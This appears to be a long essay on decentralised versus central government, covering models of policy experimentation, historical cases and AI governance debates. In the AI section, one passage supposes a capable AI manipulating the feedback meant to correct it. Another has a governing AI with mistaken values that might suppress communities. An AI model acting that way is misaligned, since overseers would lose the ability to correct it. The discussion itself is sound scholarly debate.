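In Strumpf's model, the central government has to impose the same policy everywhere. Brandeis seems to have made a similar assumption when he praised federalism for letting one state experiment without risk to the others. *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) points out that centralised governments routinely treat regions differently. A 2003 survey counted well over 100 pilot schemes in Britain in five years, enough to raise concern that the government might run out of untouched places to use. The government had tried paying young people to stay in school in 15 areas and had run anti-smoking programmes in 26. In the 1970s the Soviet leadership let Georgia copy Hungarian methods of farm management, then extended their use after harvests rose. China has run local trials on a much larger scale.

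Strumpf anticipated this objection and identified three obstacles to central trials. Constitutions sometimes forbid the central government to treat regions differently, regions chosen for the least attractive trials will resist, and a distant government may struggle to monitor many policies at once. These are good reasons to expect fewer central trials in some countries, but they don't make such trials impossible.

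Cai and Treisman use a model of elections to answer which system gives politicians more reason to experiment. The model has three districts with equal numbers of voters, and everyone in a district wants the same thing. In each of two periods, a district has either its existing policy, which is worth 0, or an untried one, which succeeds with probability q and is worth S if it succeeds and −F if it fails. Everybody sees the results of the first period before the second begins. A district with a successful policy keeps it, and the others can copy it for a benefit of γS, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the policy carries over to another district. Voters give the second period a weight of δ relative to the first.

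When districts govern themselves, each elects a government that does what is best for that district. With no other trials to copy, a district will experiment if

qS + δqS ≥ (1 − q)F

The left side is the expected benefit over two periods and the right side is the expected loss from failure. For the three districts together, one trial is worthwhile if

qS + δqS(1 + 2γ) ≥ (1 − q)F

The extra term, 2δγqS, is what the other two districts gain by copying. The host's government ignores it.

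Under central government, two candidates compete for a single national office. Each promises a programme setting out which districts will experiment, and needs to win two of the three districts.

To see what follows, take a policy with a one-in-four chance of success that is worth 12 in each period if it works. Let lessons carry over perfectly (γ = 1) and both periods count equally (δ = 1). Cai and Treisman's formulas then give these numbers of first-period trials:

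| Loss if a trial fails | Best number of trials | Independent districts | Central government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 2 on average |
| 12 | 2 | 0 | 2 on average |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 on average |

The averages appear because, for those losses, a rival can beat any programme a candidate commits to. Candidates therefore choose unpredictably, as people do in rock-paper-scissors.

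Cai and Treisman explain these results with three effects. One is the informational externality, which is free-riding again. When the loss from failure is 7.5, one district experiments and the other two wait for its results, though everyone would be better off with three trials. National candidates want votes in more than one district, so they consider at least some of the benefits of copying.

The risk-seeking effect, as the published version calls it (Cai and Treisman 2009), explains the bottom row. When a failed trial means a loss of 20, the district that hosts a single trial expects to lose 9 and each of the other two expects to gain 3, so the country as a whole expects to lose 3. But the two districts that gain are a majority, so a candidate who promises to hold the trial in the third district defeats one who promises no trial.

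The risk-conserving effect works in the opposite direction. When the loss from failure is 10, three trials would be best for the country and would give each district an expected gain of about 2.4. If only one district experimented, the other two would each expect to gain 3. A candidate can win those two by exempting them from trials, which leaves the country with too few.

In the basic version of the model, a central government never produces fewer trials than independent districts. It usually produces at least the optimal number, which independent districts never exceed. Adding districts widens the gap, because a national candidate can experiment on nearly half of them and still win, while the expected number of trials among independent districts levels off. Independent districts may also all test the same promising policy, whereas a central government can test different ones. For instance,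 it can assign each region a different speed limit to find out which saves the most lives.

This is a strong objection to Brandeis but a weaker case for central government than it first appears. In the bottom row of the table, independent districts do better because they refuse to experiment. Cai and Treisman accept this, and think it fits an older American argument that local power protects communities from risky ideas imposed from far away.

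They also point out that, of the 30 countries then in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the United States was 23rd to pass national laws on old-age pensions, disability or survivors' benefits, and last on sickness and maternity benefits. Counting the first state laws instead would raise the 23rd place only to about 18th. A province can also look like a pioneer because the provinces have prevented the national government from going first. Canadians credit Saskatchewan with pioneering public health insurance in the late 1940s, but Ottawa had tried to introduce it during the Depression and again in 1945. A constitutional tribunal stopped the first attempt, and the provinces would not agree to the second.

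The Canadian case is more persuasive than the rankings. Countries adopt welfare programmes early or late for many reasons besides federalism, and adopting a programme early does not show that a government would have dropped it if it had failed.

The model doesn't help with that last point either. In the basic version, voters understand each policy's prospects, candidates keep their promises, and whoever is in charge abandons a failed trial after one period. Hume and Diamond worried about rulers who persist with a mistake or prevent anyone from finding out that it is a mistake. Cai and Treisman also set aside the possibility that local officials know their districts better or that a large bureaucracy carries out its orders badly. These omissions can matter a great deal. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) estimate that the economic costs of centralising policymaking in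 China have significantly outweighed the benefits.

### Why the models disagree

Cheng and Li find that decentralisation produces more learning only when districts are sufficiently alike, which seems to contradict Strumpf. But they give politicians a different motive. In their model, politicians care about their reputations, and the rewards rise faster the better a reputation becomes, so a success helps them more than a failure of the same size hurts them. This gives them a reason to gamble, and when policymaking is opaque, local politicians introduce more varied policies than national ones do. Because local policies already vary, similarity between districts probably helps by making one district's results useful to another. Similarity also makes results more useful in Strumpf's model, but his officials respond by waiting for others to produce them.

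Settling this disagreement would take evidence as well as argument, and Cheng and Li's model makes a testable prediction: decentralisation should be associated with more diverse local policies in countries where policymaking is opaque, and with more uniform ones where it is transparent.

In *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, a 2013 working paper whose final version appeared in 2015, Callander and Harstad study which policies governments try as well as how many. For example, a left-leaning and a right-leaning state might both be reforming health insurance. Ideally, each would test a policy slightly closer to the middle than it prefers, so that if only one trial succeeded, the other state could use that policy. But a state whose policy appeals to its neighbour gives the neighbour a reason to wait for the result instead of experimenting itself. When the two states' preferences differ moderately,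 each therefore tests something more extreme than it wants, to force the other to experiment. Both would be better off testing their favourite policies.

Callander and Harstad's remedy is a deliberately crude central government. It does nothing until the results are known, then picks one of the two policies and imposes it on both states. Imposing a single policy is wasteful, especially if both trials succeeded. But each state competes to have its own policy chosen, which can encourage it to experiment and to choose a policy the other would find acceptable. In a 2015 Stanford Graduate School of Business article, Callander describes such federal guidance as "integral to having the laboratories working to their maximum effect".

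Their own results show that a centre that imposes uniformity helps only under narrow conditions. Leaving the states alone is better whenever each trial has at least an even chance of success. It is also better if states can pay each other for successful policies. With the right price, independent states reach the best possible outcome, which such a centre never can. Leaving them alone is also better whenever the number of states is at least one divided by the chance of success. With fifty states, a chance of 2 per cent is enough.

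In Callander and Harstad's model, more districts strengthen the case for independence, while in Strumpf's model and Cai and Treisman's they strengthen the case for the centre. In the latter two models the centre orders the trials, so each discovery is worth more when there are more districts. In Callander and Harstad's model the centre only picks a winner. When there are many states, one of the others will almost certainly succeed, and a state has little reason to pay for a trial whose result the centre will probably pass over.

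In these models, the case for central government is therefore strongest when it can order trials itself, the lessons apply widely, and local politicians would rather wait for others' results than build a reputation by experimenting. The models also assume that everyone can interpret the results, but real trials vary a lot in how clear their results are. Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, accept that free-riding and fear of risk discourage states from experimenting, but they distinguish experiments by rigour, for example by how well they rule out other causes of a result. Ten careless trials may provide less useful evidence than one rigorous trial, whichever level of government runs them.

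### Harms no locality will pay to stop

The argument for central authority is simplest when harm crosses a border. In an extension of their model, Cai and Treisman let a district relax its pollution controls to attract investment, which sends smog into the other two. The severity of the smog doesn't affect how many independent districts relax their controls, because the people who breathe it vote elsewhere. A national candidate needs some of those people's votes, so a central government may produce fewer of these experiments than independent districts do, and the country is better off when it does.

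If poor people move to wherever welfare benefits are higher, a district that keeps its benefits while its neighbours cut theirs will have to support the people who move in. It can avoid that expense only by cutting too, so all the districts may end up with lower benefits than any of their voters wanted.

Some harms stay inside a locality and continue because the majority there wants them. The usual American example is racial segregation, which southern states kept until the national government overrode them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the argument about spillovers to the whole world, on the grounds that a single country could one day release a technology capable of destroying civilisation.

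But a central government doesn't take every harm into account either, only those that fall on people whose support it needs. The candidates who test policies on a district whose votes they don't need could also put the polluting factories there. The Ostroms' alternative, an authority that covers the area a problem affects, avoids handing everything to the central government, but it is not entirely voluntary. A town that profits from polluting has no reason to join a regional pollution board unless someone can force it to.

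### Epstein on tolls and town monopolies

The economic historian S. R. Epstein thought that before about 1750, Europe's princes were often too weak to protect trade from others, whereas Montesquieu thought trade needed protection from greedy princes. Epstein's *Freedom and Growth* (2000) compared the economic results of monarchies, parliamentary states and republics, and put much of the blame for slow growth on overlapping jurisdictions. Lords, towns, guilds and religious houses had their own rights to charge tolls, make passing merchants sell in the local market, or forbid villagers to weave cloth. Anyone who gave up such a right alone lost money, even if everyone would have gained from abolishing them all.

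River tolls show the problem with dividing authority. Suppose 100 boats a year would use a river if it were free, and each extra coin of toll over the whole journey keeps one boat away. A single owner does best by charging 50 coins, which leaves 50 boats and brings in 2,500 coins. Now divide the river among four lords who set their tolls separately. Each does best by charging 20 when the others do the same, so the journey costs 80, only 20 boats sail, and the lords collect 1,600 coins in total. Merchants and lords are both worse off than under one owner. Yet no lord can gain by lowering his toll alone, because most of the benefit from the extra traffic would go to the other three.

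A ruler with authority over the whole river could fix this. Epstein argued that rulers who gained power over their territories after the Black Death did something similar for trade in general, for example by licensing new fairs that established towns opposed. He did not think republican liberty was a good substitute for such rulers. Florence used its control of the surrounding countryside to protect its own merchants and manufacturers, while the dukes of Milan were more willing to support smaller towns against large ones. Cox, in *Political Institutions, Economic Liberty, and the Great Divergence*, counts Epstein among the sceptics who responded to praise for self-governing towns and parliaments by noting how easily special interests captured them.

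Epstein's argument conflicts directly with Scheidel's point about divided power within states, but much less with Jones's theory of a states system. A duke who abolished the tolls in his own duchy still had rivals in neighboring duchies, and the river example doesn't show that all of Europe's rivers needed one ruler. Weingast's conditions for successful federalism likewise include both self-governing provinces and a ban on trade barriers between them.

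Strong rulers didn't always remove the obstacles, either. The French monarchy, the standard example of absolute rule, still had customs barriers inside France in 1789, partly because it depended on the revenue, and it took a revolution to abolish them. The German states began removing the customs barriers between them without a common government, through a union in 1834, nearly four decades before most of them joined a single empire. However, Prussia, by far the strongest member, had put heavy pressure on its smaller neighbours to join the union.

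## How the argument is applied to AI

Writers on AI have used the arguments both for many governments and for one, usually with much less history than Hume or Epstein offered. Advocates of many centres of authority tend to cite Elinor Ostrom's work and the general observation that people manage to live with disagreement, while advocates of a global authority mostly cite the example of nuclear weapons and the record of treaties.

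### Living with disagreement

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue goals that people actually endorse. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming a powerful AI at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. The proposal works best if people's wishes would then largely agree. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them Google DeepMind researchers writing in a personal capacity, doubt that they would in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They use the name "Axiom of Rational Convergence" for the idea that rational agents under ideal conditions would end up with a single ethics. They compare this axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can replace without contradiction,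 and build a theory of AI safety that does not assume convergence.

Their theory treats disagreement as permanent and has four design principles:

- Contextual grounding: an AI system gets information about the setting it works in, such as people's roles and local customs.
- Community customisation: communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets.
- Continual adaptation: a system keeps learning from approval and disapproval after its initial training.
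- Polycentric governance: users, app developers, platforms and regulators each have a defined share of the authority over how AI behaves.

For example, a comedy-writing assistant and a technical support assistant might run on the same model. People would accept a mildly offensive joke from the comedy assistant but complain if the support assistant made it. If the model cannot distinguish between the two uses, its developers have to make it bland enough for the least forgiving audience. The design would still be partly centralised, because the company that provides the model would keep basic safety limits in place.

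The evidence for the argument comes mainly from psychology and anthropology. Some moral and political disagreements persist even when people get more education, information and time to think. People also use techniques that work without understanding why, which suggests that customs can improve by means other than argument. Leibo and his co-authors also cite Ostrom's research on shared resources and appeal generally to human history as a record of people living together despite deep differences. They do not discuss Europe's rival states or compare federations with unified countries.

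This supports a claim about peace better than one about error correction. Communities with different norms can coexist for centuries without any of them abandoning a bad norm. Leibo and colleagues also doubt that anyone can reliably separate facts from opinions, which makes it hard to say what an error is. They accept that better information can settle some disputes, and the dispute over thalidomide was one of these. But when communities disagree about values, one may see another's correction as a decline. One of their own examples of a rule that held without general agreement, the federal enforcement of desegregation in the United States, also supports the case for central authority.

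Some proponents of polycentric AI governance respond to the fear that a powerful AI will seek power by arguing that the larger danger is any one company, government, AI system or alliance gaining enough power to dominate the rest. They think institutions should prevent this whatever the parties' motives, which is close to Jones's comparison of Europe's states to insurance. But a capable AI might also manipulate the feedback that is supposed to correct it. They propose designing decentralised feedback that becomes stronger when someone tries to manipulate it, but do not describe a mechanism that would do so.

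### Centralised and polycentric alignment

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other institutions, develop these principles further. They want AI to help people live well as well as avoid harm. They think this requires decentralisation because knowledge of what makes a life good is spread among the people living it, so a central definition will end in paternalism or worse. They concede that preventing harm can arguably work with some central direction.

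In the centralised arrangement the paper describes, the institution that trains a model builds in one set of values, and every later version inherits them. In the polycentric one, there are several base models, which intermediaries such as professional bodies and community groups adapt. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Groups could write their values into add-ons for a model, provided members can "freely fork and exit", that is, copy the system, change it and leave. The paper's real-world example of central control is China, where the law requires generative AI to conform to core socialist values.

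The evidence comes from experiments on models. In one, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about a thousand demographically representative people draft principles for a language model. The model trained on those principles showed less bias on several social dimensions and did equally well on standard benchmarks. Sorensen and colleagues found in 2024 that standard alignment training made models' answers less varied and less like the spread of human opinion. The second result is a good reason to worry about a bottleneck for values. But neither study compares a society that uses many differently aligned models with a society that uses one. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that few such institutions have operated at scale, and they don't show that China's rules made its AI worse or its mistakes slower to correct.

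Forking a model is much easier than emigrating, so exit might work better for AI users than it did for Sherri Chessen. However, it protects them from fewer harms. A user who switches models escapes the old model's bad answers, but not the effects of the models other people run, or a fault in a base model that every community has copied.

The paper suggests arbitration for disputes between AI agents that serve different communities, and cites work by Makridis and Ammons. The economist Christos Makridis has also applied the Ostroms' term directly to AI in "Polycentric Governance of AI" (2025). *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI* starts instead from Austrian economics, the school of Friedrich Hayek. Its evidence is the industry's short history of decentralised experiment and evolving norms. It also draws on research into "perverse" orders, in which uncoordinated choices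 produce a result nobody wanted.

Government advisers make a more practical argument. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that only networked and distributed cooperation can keep pace with AI development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* treats incompatible national rules as a fact that companies should learn to live with, because AI's effects will depend on how particular banks, laboratories and city governments use it. Both claims could be true even if divided governments were poor at correcting mistakes. The American legal scholars Hung (2026) and Cooper (2025), in *The Federalist's Dilemma*, have brought Brandeis's idea of states as laboratories into the dispute over state AI laws.

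### MacAskill's morally exploratory world

The philosopher William MacAskill comes closest to Hume's argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He worries about "value lock-in", an event after which one value system, or one set of them, persists for an extremely long time. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* gives two of his examples, a world government and a dominant AI that follows fixed rules. Since he thinks today's values are unlikely to be the right ones, he proposes a "morally exploratory world", in which societies try different values and institutions and the better ones win out over time. It would have free speech and fairly free migration, and might also have Marxist, environmentalist or anarchist charter cities, which are new cities with their own laws.

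His main historical case is ancient China. Before 221 BC, several warring kingdoms divided the country, and Confucians, Legalists, Mohists and others competed for their rulers' attention. The Qin then conquered the other kingdoms, favoured Legalism and suppressed its rivals. The succeeding Han dynasty gradually made Confucianism the official doctrine, and later dynasties mostly kept it until the twentieth century.

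This is better evidence than Diamond's story about the treasure fleets because the competition between ideas narrowed soon after political division ended, but it is still a single case. The Qin held power for only about fifteen years, so their attempt to fix the country's values failed quickly. Confucianism also absorbed much from Buddhism and Daoism over the centuries, so even the successful lock-in was fairly loose. The political division that allowed the earlier variety of ideas also brought more than two centuries of destructive war.

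MacAskill also argues that moral progress depended on luck. He thinks slavery might have survived much longer without particular campaigners, and on the Dwarkesh Podcast he suggested that if the Nazis had won the war, people today would regard the murder of the Jews as moral progress. These are reasons to distrust one's own values, but they don't show that having many governments produces better values. The history of abolition partly suggests the opposite, since abolition spread in part because the strongest state imposed it. After Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, it used its navy and diplomats to stop other countries' slave ships.

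Shenzhen, which he offers as a model for charter cities, has a similar weakness as evidence. China's central government chose the city for market reforms in 1980 and later extended them. The reforms were a centrally directed trial of the kind Cai and Treisman describe.

Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) objects to using inhabited cities as laboratories for almost any social structure. Liebmann could have made the same objection to Oklahoma's experiment, which shut him out of the ice trade. Letting people enter and leave freely would answer part of this objection, but children born in a charter city would not have chosen to live there.

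Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* makes a more damaging criticism, that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions that prevent empires and sustain different cultures. Without such institutions, a society may come to dominate others because it is richer, has more children or is better armed. MacAskill recognises part of the problem in his "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in some rules to stop anyone from locking in everything else. Somebody would then have to enforce those rules against the world's strongest society.

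### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom starts from mistakes that leave no time for correction. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. By a lucky fact of physics, real bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce.

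Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would use a destructive technology whatever the consequences. The remedies he considers include strong global governance and extremely effective preventive policing, which could require constant surveillance of everyone. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, or that humanity should build such a system now.

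This reverses the usual argument. Suppose that 190 governments each have a 0.1 per cent chance per year of releasing such a technology. The chance that at least one does so is about 17 per cent in a year and 85 per cent in a decade. If a single authority controlled the technology and had the same 0.1 per cent chance per year, the risk over a decade would be about 1 per cent. Columbus was more likely to get a ship because he could ask many courts, and for the same reason a disaster would be more likely with many governments. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a related problem the unilateralist's curse: when anyone can act alone, the decision falls to whoever most overestimates the benefits.

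The calculation assumes that a world authority would be as careful as an average government, but it might be less careful because it would have no rival to expose its mistakes. In the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. That supports Bostrom's view that experts can be badly wrong about dangerous technology, but it gives no reason to think that experts working for a world government would do better. Nuclear history also offers evidence of how reluctant states are to give up control. In 1946 the United States proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities under the Baruch Plan, and the negotiations failed.

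Bostrom earlier introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or an AI. In "What is a Singleton?" (2006), he suggests that humanity will eventually form one, partly because social organisation has grown from bands to states to international bodies. The trend is real, but it can stop for a very long time. In Scheidel's account of Europe, nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire in fifteen centuries. Bostrom also warns that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too, so he and MacAskill fear some of the same outcomes. People who agree with both of them still have to judge whether an uncontrolled technology or an uncorrectable government is the more likely disaster.

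### Lessons from treaties

"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, looks at existing international bodies and finds considerations for and against a central institution, though people cite it in favour of one.

One of its examples in favour of centralisation involves ozone depletion and climate change, which have separate treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protected the ozone layer by phasing out chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Manufacturers replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. No body had authority over both problems, so a solution to one made the other worse. Countries did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until 2016.

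Central bodies can be slow, however. The first round of negotiations under the postwar trade agreement took about eight months in 1947, while the round that began in 1986, with many more countries, took over seven years. A body may also have to weaken its rules to get every country to join. Negotiators kept the emissions targets in the Paris climate agreement non-binding, partly so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Cihon and his co-authors conclude that a well-designed body with a coherent set of issues could help, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

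These examples are stronger evidence than thought experiments about black balls because they come from real institutions. They are also selective, and they can support either side of the argument. The hydrofluorocarbon mistake lasted almost three decades under divided authority, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol corrected it without a world environment authority to order them to.

A central body would also have to be created in time to prevent a disaster. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, argues that major changes in global institutions have required a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He treats the Montreal Protocol, however, as a case where states acted quickly. If AI follows the usual pattern, governments will create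 the authority Bostrom has in mind only after the kind of disaster it was supposed to prevent.

### Central control of some risks

Many proposals divide AI governance among levels of government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, reports a rule from economics that each issue should go to the most local level of government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policies. This rule turns Brandeis's phrase "without risk to the rest of the country" into a test for who should decide. The test is easy to apply to a playground but harder to apply to AI, because officials would have to predict the spillovers in advance. A model that one town approves for its schools might later prove useful for attacking another town's computers.

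*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because these systems already influence what people know and which decisions institutions make. Central bodies would deal with catastrophic risks and dangerous concentrations of power. They could audit companies, demand evidence and keep AI out of decisions such as criminal sentencing and asylum. Communities could refuse an AI system after assessing its likely effects, and an AI's authority to make decisions would expire unless somebody renewed it. Countries would coordinate on basic rights, technical compatibility and threats to humanity's survival, and would otherwise be free to differ.

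The paper's historical example is the founding of the United States. Jefferson wanted dispersed power, Hamilton wanted a strong centre, and Madison led the design of a constitution that combined them. The example explains the proposal well but is weak evidence that it would work. The *Federalist* essays, which the paper cites, were written to argue for adopting the Constitution, so they record what its supporters hoped for. The country later fought a civil war over slavery, which the founders had largely left to the states.

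A post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that worry about states interfering in national affairs led Americans to abandon the looser Articles of Confederation. It concludes that the federal government alone should handle AI issues that affect the country's economic and political stability. This argument draws on experience with an actual system, but the failures of the 1780s concerned matters such as trade, debt and defence, and somebody still has to decide which AI issues resemble them.

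Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also want the division of authority to change with circumstances. Power would move to the centre when AI advances quickly and creates risks for the whole system, and back when the rules become too rigid. This conflicts with Weingast's condition that a central government must not be able to rewrite the division at will. The proposal includes automatic expiry dates because emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies, but these dates only help if someone can enforce them against the centre.

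Maas gives the most detailed account of the middle ground in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). He analyses AI governance as a regime complex, a collection of international bodies whose responsibilities overlap. According to Chesterman, Maas thinks these bodies can experiment and learn from each other, doubts that bans on particular AI techniques will work, and deliberately offers no blueprint.

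Chesterman finds Maas's view too hopeful. In 2024 the United Nations estimated that only seven countries belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred belonged to none. Chesterman also thinks Maas pays too little attention to companies. A few firms, based in a few countries, decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. If so, there are fewer independent decisions about the most advanced systems than the number of governments and committees would suggest.

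### A governing AI with slightly wrong values

A version of the argument applies to a governing AI, whose values might be slightly wrong in a way nobody noticed during training. Under uniform rules, everybody would live with the mistake. If communities could set their own rules and people could move between them, some communities would probably get closer to what is good for people, and others could see the results and follow their example.

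No society has tried this. Leibo and his co-authors come closest with community customisation, though they are writing about many AI systems inside human institutions. An older model is Robert Nozick's "framework for utopia" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which people form communities with very different rules and a central authority protects their right to leave. Nozick noted that someone would also have to ensure that children learned about the alternatives.

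To see when this would help, suppose a rule can be set anywhere on a numbered scale, and its harm to each resident is the square of its distance from the best setting. The AI prefers the wrong setting, but it lets five equally large communities choose their own. One chooses the AI's preferred setting, and the other four choose the settings one and two steps away on either side.

| Distance of the AI's rule from the best one | Harm per person if everyone has the AI's rule | Average harm across the five communities | Harm in the best community |
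|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 102 | 64 |

Variety alone makes the average outcome slightly worse. Once everyone has moved to the best community or copied its rule, harm is almost 90% lower if the AI's error is small, but only about a third lower if the error is large. So the argument works best when the AI's values are slightly wrong, as its supporters say, unless the AI allows much more variety.

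All this variety depends on the AI's permission, so the AI's view of the communities matters. In the table's first row, the best and worst communities are both two steps from the AI's preferred rule, so the AI would judge them equally bad. If it simply acted on its mistaken values, it would have as much reason to suppress the best community as the worst. To leave both alone, it would have to value variety for its own sake, doubt its own judgement, or face a limit that it could not remove.

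Some mistakes would also be in the framework rather than in any community's rules. The AI would have to judge which spillovers justify overruling a community and who is free to leave, and if it judged badly, nobody could escape by moving to another community. The communities might also ask the same AI for advice and so make the same errors. If it also collected the statistics, it could unintentionally hide differences between the communities by measuring the wrong things. Like Frances Kelsey, the communities would need to see the evidence for themselves and have the power to act on it.

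### Where the camps disagree

Values account for part of the dispute, since people weigh liberty and safety differently. Much of the rest depends on questions of fact:

1. Did political division make Europe more inventive? If the shared community of scholars mattered more than the borders, it may be more important that AI developers publish and criticise each other's results than that there are many of them.
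2. Did borders protect persecuted people? MacAskill's free migration and the right to fork and exit both assume that the people who most need to leave can do so.
3. Do American states learn from one another? The mixed proposals leave many decisions to local experiment, which is wasteful if nobody uses the results.
4. Can a unified state correct its own mistakes? If it can, Bostrom's global authority is less frightening, and a governing AI might tolerate useful experiments.
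5. Are American state AI laws working as experiments now, or do they mostly impose costs on people in other states?
6. Do AI mistakes stay where someone makes them, or do they cross borders and recur wherever people use similar models?
7. Does the threat of leaving still restrain a government that no longer needs people's work, taxes or military service?

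## Did political division make Europe more inventive?

The claim that borders made Europeans inventive involves two questions, why Europe stayed divided and what effects the division had. Economists have made good progress on the first, because they can simulate wars and conquests and see what borders result. The second is harder to study, and some of the best recent evidence suggests that borders kept skilled people apart.

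### Why Europe stayed divided

Jared Diamond thought Europe stayed divided because mountains, forests and an indented coastline broke it up, while China had few such barriers. But China is more mountainous than Europe. More than 33 per cent of China's traditional farming region lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent of Europe.

In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues asked whether the location of the mountains might matter more than their number. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. Their simulation starts in 1000 BC, with every hexagon an independent state, and runs to AD 1500 in 500 steps of five years.

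In each step, a hexagon may come into conflict with a neighbour, and fertile land attracts more conflicts. If one state holds both hexagons, nothing changes. If two states hold them, they go to war, and the chance that state A takes the hexagon it is fighting over from state B is

P(A wins) = A / [(A + B) × (1 + g)]

Here A and B are the total productivity of the land each state holds, and g measures how much the terrain and climate hinder an army in the harder of the two hexagons. Suppose A has resources of 30 and B has 10. On an easy plain, where g is zero, A wins 75 per cent of wars and B wins 25 per cent. In rough mountains, where g is 2, A wins 25 per cent, B wins about 8 per cent, and about 67 per cent end with no change.

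The winner adds the hexagon's productivity to its own, so it is a little more likely to win its next war. Border hexagons can also break away, and are more likely to if they are hard to fight in or if their state has a long frontier. States can also fight across short stretches of sea, but do so much less often.

The researchers ran the simulation 30 times. They measured a region's unity by squaring each state's share of its hexagons and adding up the results, so a fully united region scores 1 and a region of five equal states scores 0.2. China usually passed 0.5 after about 300 steps, or around AD 500, and was close to 1 by the end, while Western Europe was still at about 0.2.

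They then removed parts of the geography to see which ones mattered:

| What they removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | China unites and Europe stays divided |
| Differences in how productive the land is | Nearly the same |
| All obstacles from terrain, climate and sea | China unites first, and Europe follows a few centuries later |
| Both | China no longer unites before Europe |

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues conclude that topography is "sufficient but not necessary" to explain the contrast between China's unity and Europe's division. Mountains and coasts can produce it even if all land is equally fertile. China's mountains are mostly in the south and west, so they do not divide the large northern plain, and a state that won the plain could usually overpower everyone else. Europe's mountains separate several regions of similar size, such as Spain, Italy and France. Without these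 obstacles, China would still unite earlier than Europe because its best farmland is more compact.

But "not necessary" is a little too strong. In the run without obstacles, an empire from eastern Europe eventually conquers the west, so uneven farmland can explain why China united sooner but not why Europe stayed divided. Removing the obstacles also made European unity easier in a less obvious way. The formula for secession depends on difficult terrain, so nobody could secede in that run.

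The model accounts well for Rome, the great exception in European history. When the researchers either gave the Mediterranean better harvests or made the Romans better fighters, nothing like the Roman Empire appeared. When they did both, larger empires emerged, though these did not regularly reach beyond the Alps. Other runs started from the map of AD 250, with Rome still dominant and China split into three kingdoms. China tended to reunite, but if the Roman Empire collapsed, nobody restored it. This fits Scheidel's view that later attempts to rebuild the empire had little chance.

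The model does worse outside Eurasia. The basic version predicts large states in sub-Saharan Africa that never existed, and empires in Argentina and the eastern United States. The researchers corrected these errors by allowing for tropical disease, the slow spread of maize and the use of seabird droppings as fertiliser in Peru. These corrections are sensible, but the researchers chose them after seeing where the model failed, so the improved fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

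None of this tests whether division caused innovation. The model contains no inventors and, by design, no effect of political division on economic growth. The paper cites Mokyr and Scheidel for the idea that division helped Europe, but its results would be the same if division had done nothing for science.

If geography kept Europe divided, as in the model, it is less likely that Europe stayed divided because its people were already unusually inventive. But geography may also have affected invention in other ways, so it does not isolate the effect of political division. A long, indented coastline makes conquest harder but also makes trade cheaper, and trade could have spread new techniques whether Europe had one government or many.

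### The market for professors

Mokyr's argument depends on scholars being able to choose among employers. The best evidence that they could comes from *The Academic Market and the Rise of Universities* (2024), by de la Croix, Docquier and colleagues. They assembled records of 47,897 scholars at 198 universities and similar institutions between 1000 and 1800. They estimate that this is slightly over a third of everyone who taught at these institutions, with famous scholars better covered than obscure ones.

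The researchers scored each scholar's ability by his presence in Wikipedia and in a catalogue of the world's libraries. A scholar with no entry in either got zero, and the best scored around 10. They based a university's reputation at any date on the five best scholars who had taught there in the previous 25 years and had since finished their careers. They then estimated how about 33,000 scholars with known birthplaces chose among the universities open to them, which averaged 86 per scholar.

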